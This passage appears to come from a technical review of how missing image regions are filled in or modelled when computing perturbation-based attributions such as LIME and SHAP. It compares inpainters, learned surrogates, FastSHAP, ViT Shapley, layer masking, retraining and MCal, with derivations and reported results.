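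POMELO's maps overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than LIME's did, particularly with the normalising flow. The mean-colour filler was the most repeatable, as in Lindl and colleagues' experiment.

Unlike the other fillers, though, POMELO has no visible set, so it does not estimate v(S). Its scores depend on how much the pixels in a segment change, not on whether their information has been removed. It also cannot separate features that change together. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond person has blue eyes. The generator would always alter hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both even if the classifier used only the hair. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations in the data, and acknowledge that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together. But the map would mislead an engineer who wants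 to know what the classifier itself uses, just as conditional credit for a patch of sky would.

### Content that does not belong

An inpainter can also fail by adding evidence. In 50 photographs of birds, Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and had DeepFill reconstruct the surroundings. It put feathers and beaks in the background. When they hid the bird instead, it produced realistic scenery. DeepFill had learned to extend a background across a gap but had not been trained to generate one around an isolated object.

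This matters for the choice between FIDO's two versions. Chang and colleagues preferred the version that preserves the prediction while replacing everything else, because the version that destroys the prediction produced more artefacts. Many small changes to an image can raise the probability of one of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred to destroy the prediction, because preserving it requires the kind of filling that DeepFill does badly. Their method located objects better than FIDO-CA, with an error of 24.0% against 27.9%, but the two methods also differed in several other ways.

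LIME, SHAP and RISE can't avoid the problem by choosing one direction, because many of their masks hide at least half the image. The inpainter must then generate much of the image from a few fragments.

Newer generators do not remove the difficulty. *Object-level Scene Deocclusion* (2024) reports that when Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model, was used to complete an album partly covered by a teddy bear, it could complete the bear instead. Masking the entire bear could lead to new and unexpected objects. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025), which uses Stable Diffusion to score attributions, limits the filled area to half the picture, because with larger areas the model often just adds another object of the class it was prompted to generate. Stable Diffusion also fails to capture some of ImageNet's more specialised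 classes.

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to examine a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The researchers edited one kind of object at a time instead of sampling random subsets, so the results are easy to check by eye. They replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 photographs with a confident detection. The detector found no seals in 36 of the edited photographs, and its average confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108.

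They then asked for boats in place of the seals. Only 20 of the 44 attempts gave a plausible boat, and the detector reported a seal in ten of those. The boats had supplied new evidence for a seal, probably because their outlines and textures resembled those of seals. A method that recorded only the output would miss this and conclude from the ten pictures that the original seals had hardly mattered. Because the pictures looked realistic, the errors show a real weakness in how the detector handles boats, but they reveal little about why it recognised the original seals.

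Aghakishiyeva and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion after comparing four inpainters on their own photographs. LaMa, which did very well on ImageNet, often produced unrealistic or incomplete fillings on these photographs. A low Fréchet distance on one image collection therefore does not guarantee realistic fillings on another. The team also used text prompts asking for a natural background, which make removal more reliable but change the distribution of the fillings. The inpainter no longer fills in what the visible regions make likely, which might include another seal.

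One precaution is to repeat the analysis with a different type of inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this in a study of which objects matter most when people and AI models describe a scene. The researchers recreated all 1,306 of their diffusion-based edits with a GAN, and the main difference between people and AI models persisted. Such agreement makes it less likely that a result is an artifact of one inpainter, although two inpainters can share a fault.

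### One filling is not an average

In the seal study, two fillings looked almost the same, but the detector found nothing with one and reported a seal with a confidence of 0.45 with the other. An attribution based on only one of them would depend on which filling happened to be generated.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that FIDO-CA does not compute the average in the conditional value function, because CA-GAN always returns the same filling for the same image and mask. The objection also applies to LIME-G, which uses the same network, and to LILI, because LaMa fills the masked region in one pass without random sampling.

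The aircraft example shows how much this can matter. With only the sky visible, the conditional output is 0.9, because 90% of such pictures contain an aircraft. An inpainter that always chooses the likeliest content draws an aircraft every time, and the output is 1. An inpainter that favours empty backgrounds never draws one, and the output is 0. If the other outputs are correct, the scores are as follows:

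| Filling when only the sky is visible | Output | Aircraft | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Always an aircraft | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never an aircraft | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Every picture in the last two rows is plausible, and the classifier's output on each is correct. The scores are still wrong as estimates of the conditional version, and drawing more masks would not improve them. The fillings must therefore occur with the right frequencies as well as stay on the manifold.

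Averaging the fillings before running the classifier does not solve the problem either. The average of nine pictures with an aircraft and one without shows a slightly transparent aircraft, which is again off the manifold. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) use averaged fillings in a benchmark for data on human movement, heart signals and sound. They note that the prediction for an average filling generally differs from the average prediction. Their synthetic datasets have known distributions, so they could calculate exact Shapley values for this version of the problem. Generative fillers improved the attributions only when the generator's conditional distribution was accurate, and the grouping of features mattered more than the choice of filler. The benchmark contains no photographs, for which nobody can calculate the correct values.

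Yi and colleagues built a generator that does sample. PatchSampler, which they trained on the classifier's own training pictures, predicts a square of 8 by 8 pixels from the surrounding square of 24 by 24. Their method hides one small square at a time, draws N fillings for it and averages the classifier's outputs:

p(c | x without patch i) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n p(c | x with filling n in patch i)

The patch's attribution is the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to this average. For one photograph of a ptarmigan, the original probability of the right class was 0.44. An older method, which drew random pixel values from a bell curve, lowered it to 0.19 when it replaced part of the bird and to 0.16 when it replaced part of the background. With PatchSampler, replacing the background made no notable difference.

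On 5,000 photographs, the deletion metric was slightly better with PatchSampler than with CA-GAN, which fits the argument for averaging. But the generators differ in more than whether they sample, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. PatchSampler also has a much easier task than a filler for LIME, because everything around the hidden square is visible, whereas LIME would often hide most of the surroundings too.

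### What several fillings would cost

Yi and colleagues used eight fillings per patch, and processing one image took up to thirty minutes on a single GPU. They report that two fillings gave almost the same maps as eight. Since the time grows in proportion to the number of fillings, using two would cut it to about a quarter.

For LIME, the running time depends mainly on the generator. LaMa adds about 8 seconds to an explanation with 1,000 masks, but it always fills a given mask in an image the same way. Ademi and colleagues' diffusion model can produce varied fillings, but it takes 35 seconds for 1,000 small portraits, compared with 5 seconds for their normalising flow and 2 for simple fillers. Stable Diffusion is far slower. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues measured 3 seconds per picture with their faster type of mask. At that speed, 1,000 fillings would take 50 minutes, and eight fillings for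 each of 1,000 masks would take 6.6 hours.

Eight fillings per mask may be unnecessary, however. LIME, SHAP and RISE scores are weighted sums of the classifier's outputs, and the weights depend only on the masks. If each mask gets one filling, drawn at random from the correct conditional distribution, the errors average out over the masks and the expected scores are the same as with full averaging. In the aircraft example, the output with only the sky visible would be 1 for nine queries in ten and 0 for the rest, giving a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 500 such queries, the standard error of the average is about 0.013. Yi and colleagues' method benefits less from this because it takes the logarithm of each patch's average separately.

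So one filling per mask can be enough if the generator draws it at random and with the right frequencies. DeepFill and LaMa don't draw at random. Diffusion models can, if the random seed changes from query to query, but in the seal study Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the seed to make their results reproducible. It is unknown whether any current generator gets the frequencies right for a photograph with half its regions hidden, since a photograph comes with only one version of what was there.

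## Can the expected prediction be learned directly from partly hidden images?

The conditional value function is the classifier's average output over the plausible contents of the hidden regions. An inpainter has to generate those contents with the right probabilities before the classifier can turn them into outputs. A surrogate is a second model that learns to predict the average output directly from the visible regions, without generating the hidden contents.

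To train a surrogate g, the original classifier f first computes its output f(x) on an intact picture x. A fixed marker then replaces randomly chosen regions of x, and the surrogate receives the masked picture x_S. Training adjusts the weights of g to reduce the squared error (f(x) − g(x_S))² over many pictures and masks. The original classifier never receives a masked picture, and it has to process each training picture only once, however many masks are used. The surrogate trains on masked pictures, so they are within its training distribution. For black-and-white digits, Frye and colleagues mark hidden pixels with −1, a value that no real pixel has, so the surrogate can distinguish hidden pixels from black ones.

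### Why the best surrogate gives the conditional average

Fix a visible set S with contents x_S. Many complete pictures may share these contents, and f may give each a different output, but the surrogate has to give them all the same answer, c. Its expected squared error is

E[ (f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S ] = Var[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] + (v(S) − c)²

where v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] is the conditional value function. To get the right-hand side, write f(X) − c as (f(X) − v(S)) + (v(S) − c) and expand the square. The cross term disappears because f(X) − v(S) averages zero. The variance does not depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = v(S).

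In the aircraft example, 90% of the pictures with open sky contain an aircraft. When only the sky is visible, an answer of c has an error of 0.09 + (0.9 − c)². The error is 0.25 for an answer of 0.5, 0.10 for an answer of 1 and 0.09 for the best answer, 0.9. No surrogate can have an error below 0.09, because pictures with the same visible sky may or may not contain an aircraft.

With larger image models, the usual loss is the KL divergence D(f(x) ‖ g(x_S)) instead of the squared error, and it has the same optimum. Its only term that depends on g is −Σ_c f_c(x) ln g_c(x_S). Averaging over the hidden contents turns f_c(x) into v_c(S), and the sum is smallest when g_c = v_c(S) for every class. Since v_c(S) is an average of probabilities, its log-odds can differ from the average log-odds, which matters if the attribution is on the logit scale. If two equally likely contents give a class probabilities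 of 0.99 and 0.5, the average probability is 0.745, with log-odds of 1.07, but the average of the two log-odds is 2.30.

The derivation assumes unlimited data. With a limited set of images, the surrogate has to generalise from images that it treats as similar. If it memorises its training images instead, it can recognise each one from a single region and return f(x). All regions then get equal scores, as they do when Sundararajan and Najmi's method finds only one exact match. The fit therefore has to be measured on images that the surrogate was not trained on.

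### Surrogate or autoencoder

Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with an estimator that generates the hidden content. It is based on a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder q compresses a picture into a short code z and a decoder p turns codes back into pictures. They added a masked encoder r, which receives only the visible pixels and learns to predict which codes the full encoder would give the whole picture. To fill a gap, one draws a code from r and lets the decoder draw a picture from it:

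p̂(x′ | x_S) = ∫ p(x′ | z) r(z | x_S) dz

Training maximises

E_q[ ln p(x′ | z) ] − D( q(z | x′) ‖ r(z | x_S) ) − β D( q(z | x′) ‖ p(z) )

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The divergence between q and r penalises differences between the masked and full encoders, and the β term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, p(z). For MNIST digits, each code had 16 numbers.

Frye and colleagues compared the estimators by taking the squared difference between f(x) on the intact input and the estimate of v(S), then averaging it over test inputs, classes and visible sets drawn with the Shapley weights.

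| Data | Marginal filling | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |
| Survey of drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |

For comparison, an estimator that ignored the digit and assigned each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would score about 0.09, if the network is nearly certain of every digit and the digits are equally common.

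As with the aircraft, the error can't reach zero, because half a digit may belong to a 3 or an 8. The surrogate's error on MNIST is 0.0121, so the lowest possible error is no higher than that. At least 0.0136 of the autoencoder's error and at least 0.0327 of marginal filling's are therefore avoidable, though a little of that may be noise from averaging too few fillings. The drug survey has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error from matching respondents, and the surrogate almost reached it.

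The comparison favors the surrogate because it is trained to minimize the same error that the table reports. The surrogate was also more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 over ten training runs on MNIST, compared with 0.0005 for the autoencoder. It needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision, because it returns the average prediction directly instead of sampling ways to fill in the hidden pixels. Even so, the published digit maps used 16,000 samples per pixel, or about 12.5 million per digit.

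### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, removed most of that cost with a further network, the explainer, which receives an intact picture and returns all its scores at once. They divided each picture into 196 squares and used a ResNet-50 for the classifier, the surrogate and, with new final layers, the explainer. The explainer needs no known Shapley values to learn from. It minimises

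E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{j ∈ S} φ_j(x) )² ]

where v comes from the surrogate and the masks follow KernelSHAP's weights. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each picture, while the explainer learns one solution for the whole collection. The optimum is the Shapley values, provided that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). For images, Jethani and colleagues dropped that condition and found that the maps were still good.

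The table gives their results on Imagenette, a collection of 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The two accuracy columns give the average accuracy as squares are removed or added in order of their scores.

| Method | Value function | Accuracy while removing (lower is better) | Accuracy while adding (higher is better) | Minutes for 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | zero filler | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
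| KernelSHAP | surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| FastSHAP | surrogate | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The two KernelSHAP rows are the most informative because they differ only in the value function. The surrogate did better on both measures, but the accuracies came from another network trained on masked pictures in much the same way, which favours the surrogate. FastSHAP and the second version of KernelSHAP estimate the same scores, so the differences between them must come from estimation error. Nobody can calculate the exact scores for 196 squares to see which is closer.

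Training took 146 minutes for FastSHAP and 73 minutes for KernelSHAP with a surrogate. KernelSHAP takes 35 seconds to explain each picture, so FastSHAP's explainer makes up for its training time within a few hundred pictures.

### ViT Shapley

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applied the same two steps to a vision transformer with 196 patches. The surrogate is a fine-tuned copy of the classifier that masks attention to hidden patches, which has the same effect as dropping their tokens. During training, every number of visible patches was equally likely.

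Without fine-tuning, the predictions were reasonable when under a quarter of the patches were hidden, but they moved further from the original predictions as more were hidden. Fine-tuning on masked images helped considerably. It worked about equally well whether the network ignored the hidden patches or received zeros in their place, so the way patches are hidden seems to matter little after such training.

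The ViT Shapley explainer took 19 hours to train on Imagenette and 60 hours on MURA, a collection of X-rays of bones and joints, using two graphics processors. It then explained a picture in 10 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for RISE. On the deletion metric, where lower is better, it scored 0.691 on Imagenette, compared with 0.860 for RISE and 0.951 for random maps. On MURA, the scores were 0.307, 0.573 and 0.847 respectively. The surrogate also produced the predictions for this test, but ViT Shapley still did best in a related test with a separately trained network.

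For 100 photographs, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on the surrogate until it converged, which took between 30 minutes and two hours per picture. The explainer's scores correlated at nearly 0.8 with the converged ones, and ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to match that accuracy. But the converged scores reached 0.589 on the deletion metric, clearly better than the explainer's, so the explainer adds a noticeable error of its own.

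They also prove a bound on that error:

E‖φ̂ − φ‖₂ ≤ √( 2 H_{d−1} (L − L*) )

L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss with exact Shapley values, and H_{d−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For 196 patches, L must be within 0.00085 of L* to guarantee an average distance of at most 0.1, and L* is unknown. The bound also assumes the surrogate's outputs are correct, so it doesn't measure how well they match the conditional value function.

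### InstaSHAP

An explainer can give a patch different scores depending on the rest of the picture. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, train an additive model instead, in which the contribution of each patch depends only on its own contents:

F(x) = φ_∅ + φ_1(x_1) + … + φ_d(x_d)

They fit the model to a surrogate's outputs using masks drawn according to KernelSHAP's weights, and include patch j's contribution, φ_j, only when that patch is visible. The fitted contributions then serve as the Shapley values without further calculation. On synthetic data with ten features, this method gave more accurate scores than FastSHAP.

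For images, they fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 and additive versions of it for 300 epochs on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The ordinary network identified the species correctly in 65.0% of photographs and the additive one in 33.2%. For the 37 bird families, their accuracies were 81.8% and 53.7%. Letting the additive network combine blocks of three by three patches raised its species accuracy only to 46.8%.

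Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies the network, because one score per patch cannot express how patches work together. As a general test, they propose that a classifier's SHAP scores can usually be trusted if an additive model can match its accuracy. The bird results show that the network needs combinations of patches, but they are a poor measure of the error in SHAP scores, because a patch's SHAP score can change with the rest of the picture, unlike its contribution in the additive model.

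The test can also pass too easily when regions depend on each other. The aircraft detector is additive because its output depends on only one region. Yet the conditional Shapley value of the aircraft is 0.30 when there is open sky and 0.70 when there is not, because open sky is itself evidence of an aircraft. An additive model must give the aircraft the same score in both pictures. Enouen and Liu themselves prove that some additive models still have interactions in the conditional sense when the inputs are correlated.

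### Where a surrogate can go wrong

Every new or updated classifier needs a new surrogate. An autoencoder or inpainter is trained only on the images, so it can work with any number of classifiers for the same data.

A single surrogate also has to cover an enormous number of masks. On tabular data, Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, report that training a separate model for each visible set is usually more accurate, but 196 squares have about 10^59 visible sets. In theory, the way of drawing the masks doesn't affect the optimum as long as every mask is possible. With limited training, the surrogate fits common masks better than rare ones, and what is common varies greatly between the methods:

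| How the masks are drawn (196 squares) | 10 or fewer visible | 88 to 108 visible | 10 or fewer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's weights (FastSHAP's surrogate) | 25% | 4% | 25% |
| Every size equally likely (ViT Shapley's surrogate) | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| Every mask equally likely (FastSHAP's test network) | almost none | 87% | almost none |

FastSHAP's surrogate would therefore be a risky choice for LIME or RISE, which hide about half the image. The bottom row also casts some doubt on FastSHAP's accuracy results. The test network was applied to images with anywhere from none to all of the squares hidden, but if it was trained on masks over the same squares, almost all of those masks hid between 70 and 126.

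Superpixel borders follow the outlines of objects, so a surrogate could learn to recognise a hidden dog from the shape of the hidden area. FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and InstaSHAP avoid this problem by using a fixed grid.

Even a perfect surrogate can describe the data rather than the classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the best surrogate returns the true probability of the class given the visible regions, regardless of which regions the classifier uses. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this on the drug survey. They trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the ten features, and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single fixed model.

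ViT Shapley's maps often highlight the sky around a parachute or the face of a man holding a fish. Covert and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on such backgrounds. That may be true, but conditional scores also gave weight to the sky in the aircraft example, where the classifier ignored it. Running the original classifier on parachutes against other backgrounds would show whether it uses the sky.

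### Checking the fit at each size

A surrogate with a low average error can still fit poorly at some sizes of visible set. Covert and colleagues therefore plot how far the surrogate's predictions on masked images are from the classifier's predictions on the intact ones, against the number of patches removed. The curve rises even for a perfect surrogate, because hiding more of the image leaves more uncertainty. With squared error, the two effects can be partly separated, since the error at each size is the unavoidable variance plus the surrogate's average squared distance from v(S).

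The correct values at both ends of the curve are known. When the whole image is visible, the surrogate should reproduce f(x) exactly. When nothing is visible, it should return the classifier's average output over all images, and its error should equal the variance of those outputs.

Between the ends, the unavoidable part of the error cannot grow as more squares become visible. If the error is larger with 150 squares visible than with 100, the surrogate's mean squared distance from v(S) at 150 is at least the difference. A stricter check is to train an extra surrogate on masks of a single size, much as Olsen and Christensen train one model per size for tabular data. If the general surrogate has an error of 0.050 at that size and the single-size one 0.040, the general one has a mean squared distance of at least 0.010 from v(S), or a typical error of at least 0.1 in the output. If the two errors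 match, both surrogates may still have the same fault, so the earlier check on masked pictures grouped by output is also worth running separately for each size.

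## Can the classifier be made to accept missing regions?

A surrogate is a separate model used in place of the original classifier whenever part of the image is hidden. Researchers have also tried to make the classifier itself handle missing regions. Token dropping and layer masking keep the trained weights but change how the network processes an incomplete image. Retraining changes the weights, while a method called MCal corrects the network's outputs without changing the network.

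### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Every later layer works on the set of tokens. The main step in a layer replaces each token i with a weighted average over all tokens j:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij u_j, with α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Here u_j is the content that token j contributes, and s_ij measures how relevant token j is to token i. The formula works for any number of tokens. To hide a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token after adding position information, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Setting s_ij to a large negative number for every hidden j has the same effect on the visible tokens, because exp(s_ij) is then practically zero. If four tokens are equally relevant and two are hidden, the weight of each remaining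 token rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

The output then cannot depend on the hidden content or on a filler colour. It can still depend on the shape of the hole, because the positions of the remaining tokens show which ones are missing. When Covert and colleagues retrained transformers on masked pictures, the networks apparently used the locations of the hidden patches, and the ranking of attribution methods changed when the positional encodings were removed. This suggests that token dropping is sensitive to the mask's shape, although Balasubramanian and Feizi describe it as completely insensitive.

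Dropping tokens does not work with RISE's soft-edged masks, because a token is either present or absent. It works only roughly with superpixels, because their borders cut through patches. Jain and colleagues drop every token that overlaps a hidden superpixel, which removes more of the picture than the mask asks for. LIME keeps each superpixel with probability one half, so a token that straddles two superpixels stays in only a quarter of the queries. Replacing the superpixels with a grid that matches the patches avoids this problem.

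It is less clear whether a transformer handles missing tokens well without special training, since during ordinary training it always receives all 196 tokens. Jain and colleagues trained one ViT-S on whole images, with only random crops and flips as augmentation, and another with half the tokens dropped. As more tokens were removed, the two models kept their original predictions about equally often, so Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers need no retraining. However, Covert and colleagues' larger transformers did need it, on both Imagenette and bone X-rays.

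Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class, while Covert and colleagues measured the divergence between whole probability distributions, which can grow substantially before the top class changes. The second measure matters more here because attributions are computed from the probabilities or logits. The studies also used different pretraining and datasets, and a transformer that tolerates missing tokens on ImageNet may not do so on X-rays.

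### Layer masking

A convolutional network needs a complete grid, so it cannot accept an image with regions removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking approximates removal by passing the mask through the network along with the image.

In a convolutional layer with a three-by-three filter, the output is valid where the filter covers only visible cells and useless where it covers only hidden ones. Outputs are harder to handle where the filter covers both. Discarding them would remove another ring of the visible region at every layer until little was left. Keeping them, with the hidden cells set to zero, creates a sharp artificial edge to which the filters respond strongly.

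Balasubramanian and Feizi keep the outputs but soften the edge first. Each layer with a filter of width k goes through three steps:

1. Set the hidden cells to zero, then fill those next to the edge with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat this k times, moving inwards. A hidden cell with visible neighbours of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.4.
2. Run the layer as usual on the padded grid.
3. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.

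In symbols, with g for the layer, x for its input and m for the mask,

(x, m) → ( g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m) )

Layers that treat each cell separately need no padding. When a ResNet adds a block's input to its output, a cell stays visible only if it is visible in both. Near the end, the network averages each feature over the whole grid, and layer masking divides this average by the fraction of cells that are visible so that hidden cells do not lower it. The remaining layers run unchanged.

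The third step shrinks the holes. In a ResNet-50, an isolated hole of 16 by 16 pixels corresponds to 4 by 4 cells after the first convolution and pooling, but applying the rule leaves only one of those 16 cells marked as hidden. The other 15 contain values computed partly from the padding. Layer masking therefore does use a filler, a smooth continuation of the visible surroundings that it recomputes at each layer.

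Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests suggest that this filler provides most of the benefit. They averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over several kinds of regions, orders of removal and hidden fractions. The average was 0.440 with grey filler, 0.450 with layer masking and zero padding, and 0.560 with the full method. Padding and masking only the first half of the network's blocks gave 0.510.

The improvement was much larger with scattered squares, the hardest case for an ordinary ResNet. The network's accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half the squares hidden. LIME maps improved too. When the 20 highest-scoring squares in each of 512 pictures were greyed out, accuracy was 0.701 for maps made with black filler, 0.609 for grey filler and 0.334 for layer masking. This is fairly strong evidence that layer masking improves the maps, because the test favours maps made with grey filler.

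Layer masking works on single pixels, so it can follow the outline of any superpixel. But it requires accessing every layer of the network and writing a masked version of each layer type.

### Training with missing patches

Retraining adds images with missing regions to the training data, so they are no longer out of distribution. Blacking out half the squares during training largely fixed the problem in Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50, and took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A network trained this way on the true labels learns to estimate the probability of each label given the visible regions. Covert and colleagues point out that this is the conditional value function of an ideal classifier. A surrogate instead learns to imitate one particular classifier.

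Some networks have already had such training as a side effect. To improve accuracy, popular training recipes distort or partly cover the images and fill the empty areas with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared networks trained with and without this. The table gives each network's accuracy as squares of the image are hidden in random order, averaged over the fraction hidden.

| Network | Grey areas in training? | Black filler | Grey filler | Layer masking |
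|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| DenseNet | no | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | yes | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3 | yes | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet | yes | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

For the networks trained on images with grey areas, plain grey filler worked better than layer masking. Good results with grey did not always extend to another colour, since EfficientNet did well with grey squares but badly with black ones. Knowing how a classifier was trained therefore helps in choosing a filler for it.

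Several widely used vision transformers were also trained with masked patches. Masked autoencoder pretraining, introduced in 2021, drops the tokens for three quarters of the patches and passes only the rest to the main network. Meta trained DINOv2 partly to predict the features of masked patches, but replaced those patches with a special token instead of dropping them. In both cases, later fine-tuning on whole images could weaken the model's tolerance for missing patches. If a classifier's training recipe is unpublished, the only way to find out whether it tolerates missing patches is to hide some and check its predictions.

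Training on images with missing regions does not remove every clue a mask provides. The ResNet-50 with the newer recipe still recognised some objects, such as sunglasses, from the outline of the patch that covered them. Balasubramanian and Feizi doubt that more training would easily fix this. The outline does predict the label, so training on masked images encourages a network to use it.

### Correcting the logits with MCal

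Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper correction. Their method, MCal, needs only the classifier's logits z. It multiplies them by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

R(z) = Wz + b

For a classifier with m classes, W has m² entries and b has m. To fit them, one hides random patches in a collection of pictures and minimises

L(W, b) = E[ −ln softmax( W f(x′) + b )_C ]

where f(x′) denotes the logits for the masked picture x′, and C is the class that the classifier predicted for the intact picture. The true labels play no part.

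The corrected logits are linear in W and b, and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so the loss is convex in W and b and any local minimum is a global one. Sridhar and colleagues infer that training always converges to the same solution, which is slightly too strong. Adding the same number to every entry of b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many solutions are equally good. With more parameters than pictures, the loss may also fall towards zero without the correction improving on new pictures. The correction has 20 parameters for a classifier with four classes, but 1,001,000 for one with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large values or restricting W to its diagonal in such cases.

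Because the bias depends on how much is hidden, they recommend fitting a separate W and b for each hiding rate and using the pair whose rate is closest to the query's. For images, they fitted 16 pairs.

They tested MCal with black patches on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, using brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of breast tissue. The table shows the missingness bias, which is the KL divergence between the class frequencies predicted on masked and intact pictures. Lower values are better.

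| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Masked attention (token dropping) | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining, each patch hidden with probability 1/2 | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| Temperature scaling (all logits divided by one number) | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
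| Separate scale and offset for each class | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

Token dropping barely helped here, and on brain scans the bias was higher than with black patches. This supports Covert and colleagues' view that a transformer needs some training with missing patches. Temperature scaling cannot change which class scores highest, so it should not change this measure. The differences of up to 0.005 between its row and the uncorrected one are presumably due to chance.

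MCal beat retraining on two of the three datasets, but the comparison was uneven because MCal had a separate correction for each hiding rate, while a single retrained network had to handle all the rates. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with only one correction usually did worse than retraining. In a follow-up on tabular data, retraining sometimes overtook MCal when they trained for longer.

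### MCal as a restricted estimate of a value function

Sridhar and colleagues present MCal as a way to reduce bias and do not relate it to a value function. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that MCal's loss implies one.

Suppose the correction could be any function of the masked picture, returning probabilities q. Let π_c be the probability that the classifier predicted class c for the intact picture, given the masked one. Among all pictures that look like x′ after masking, the average loss is

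E[ −ln q_C | x′ ] = −Σ_c π_c ln q_c = H(π) + D(π ‖ q)

The entropy H(π) does not depend on q, and the divergence D(π ‖ q) is zero only if q = π. The best unrestricted correction is therefore the probability of the clean prediction given the masked picture. If the masked picture also reveals which patches are hidden, this equals

π_c = E[ 1{f predicts c for X} | X_S = x_S ]

where the term in braces counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. This is a conditional value function, and it shares the property that regions can earn credit for what they imply about other regions. (Black patches don't always reveal the mask. Brain scans have black borders, so a black patch may be hidden or may really be empty.)

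MCal falls short of the usual conditional value function in three ways. It predicts the top class instead of the probabilities, it depends on the masked image only through the logits, and it can only apply an affine map to them.

The aircraft example shows the effect of using the top class. Suppose a classifier gives "aircraft" a probability of 0.6 when there is an aircraft and 0.4 when there isn't. With only the sky visible, the usual conditional value is 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.58. MCal's target is 0.9, the same as for a classifier that gives probabilities of 1 and 0 instead.

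The problem is worse when nothing is hidden. The target is always the class with the largest logit, so multiplying all the logits by a larger number always reduces the loss. A correction fitted at that hiding rate therefore has no best solution, and it makes the predictions more confident the longer it trains. With two classes, multiplying the logits by ten turns a probability of 0.60 into 0.98. SHAP's scores would then add up to a prediction the classifier never made. Leaving intact pictures uncorrected would prevent this, and using the classifier's probabilities as targets would fix the example with the sky. The loss would still be convex.

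### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues nearly eliminated missingness bias on three image collections by applying a linear correction to the model's outputs. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial artefact of the output space rather than a deep flaw in how the network represents images, but acknowledge that it may be harder to correct in other kinds of model.

The bias measure compares only class frequencies, so it misses errors that cancel out. For example, raising the "tumor" logit until the frequencies matched would reduce the measured bias to zero, even if the wrong scans changed class. MCal improved accuracy on masked images, which is better evidence, but the results do not show how much of the lost accuracy MCal could have recovered.

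The matrix W cannot recover information that is missing from the logits. If a scan with a visible tumour and a scan without one get the same logits after masking, MCal gives them the same output. A retrained network could learn to tell them apart. Even when the logits contain the information, an affine map can only make the log-odds between two classes change linearly with the logits, so it could not correct a classifier whose masked outputs near zero mostly come from healthy scans and whose large outputs, positive or negative, mostly come from tumours.

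A correction, like an error from a filler, can change the ranking of regions only if it depends on which regions are hidden. MCal's vector b depends at most on how many are hidden. For attributions based on the logit, MCal could therefore remove a large skew in the predictions through b alone without changing the ranking, and any improvement in the ranking must come from W.

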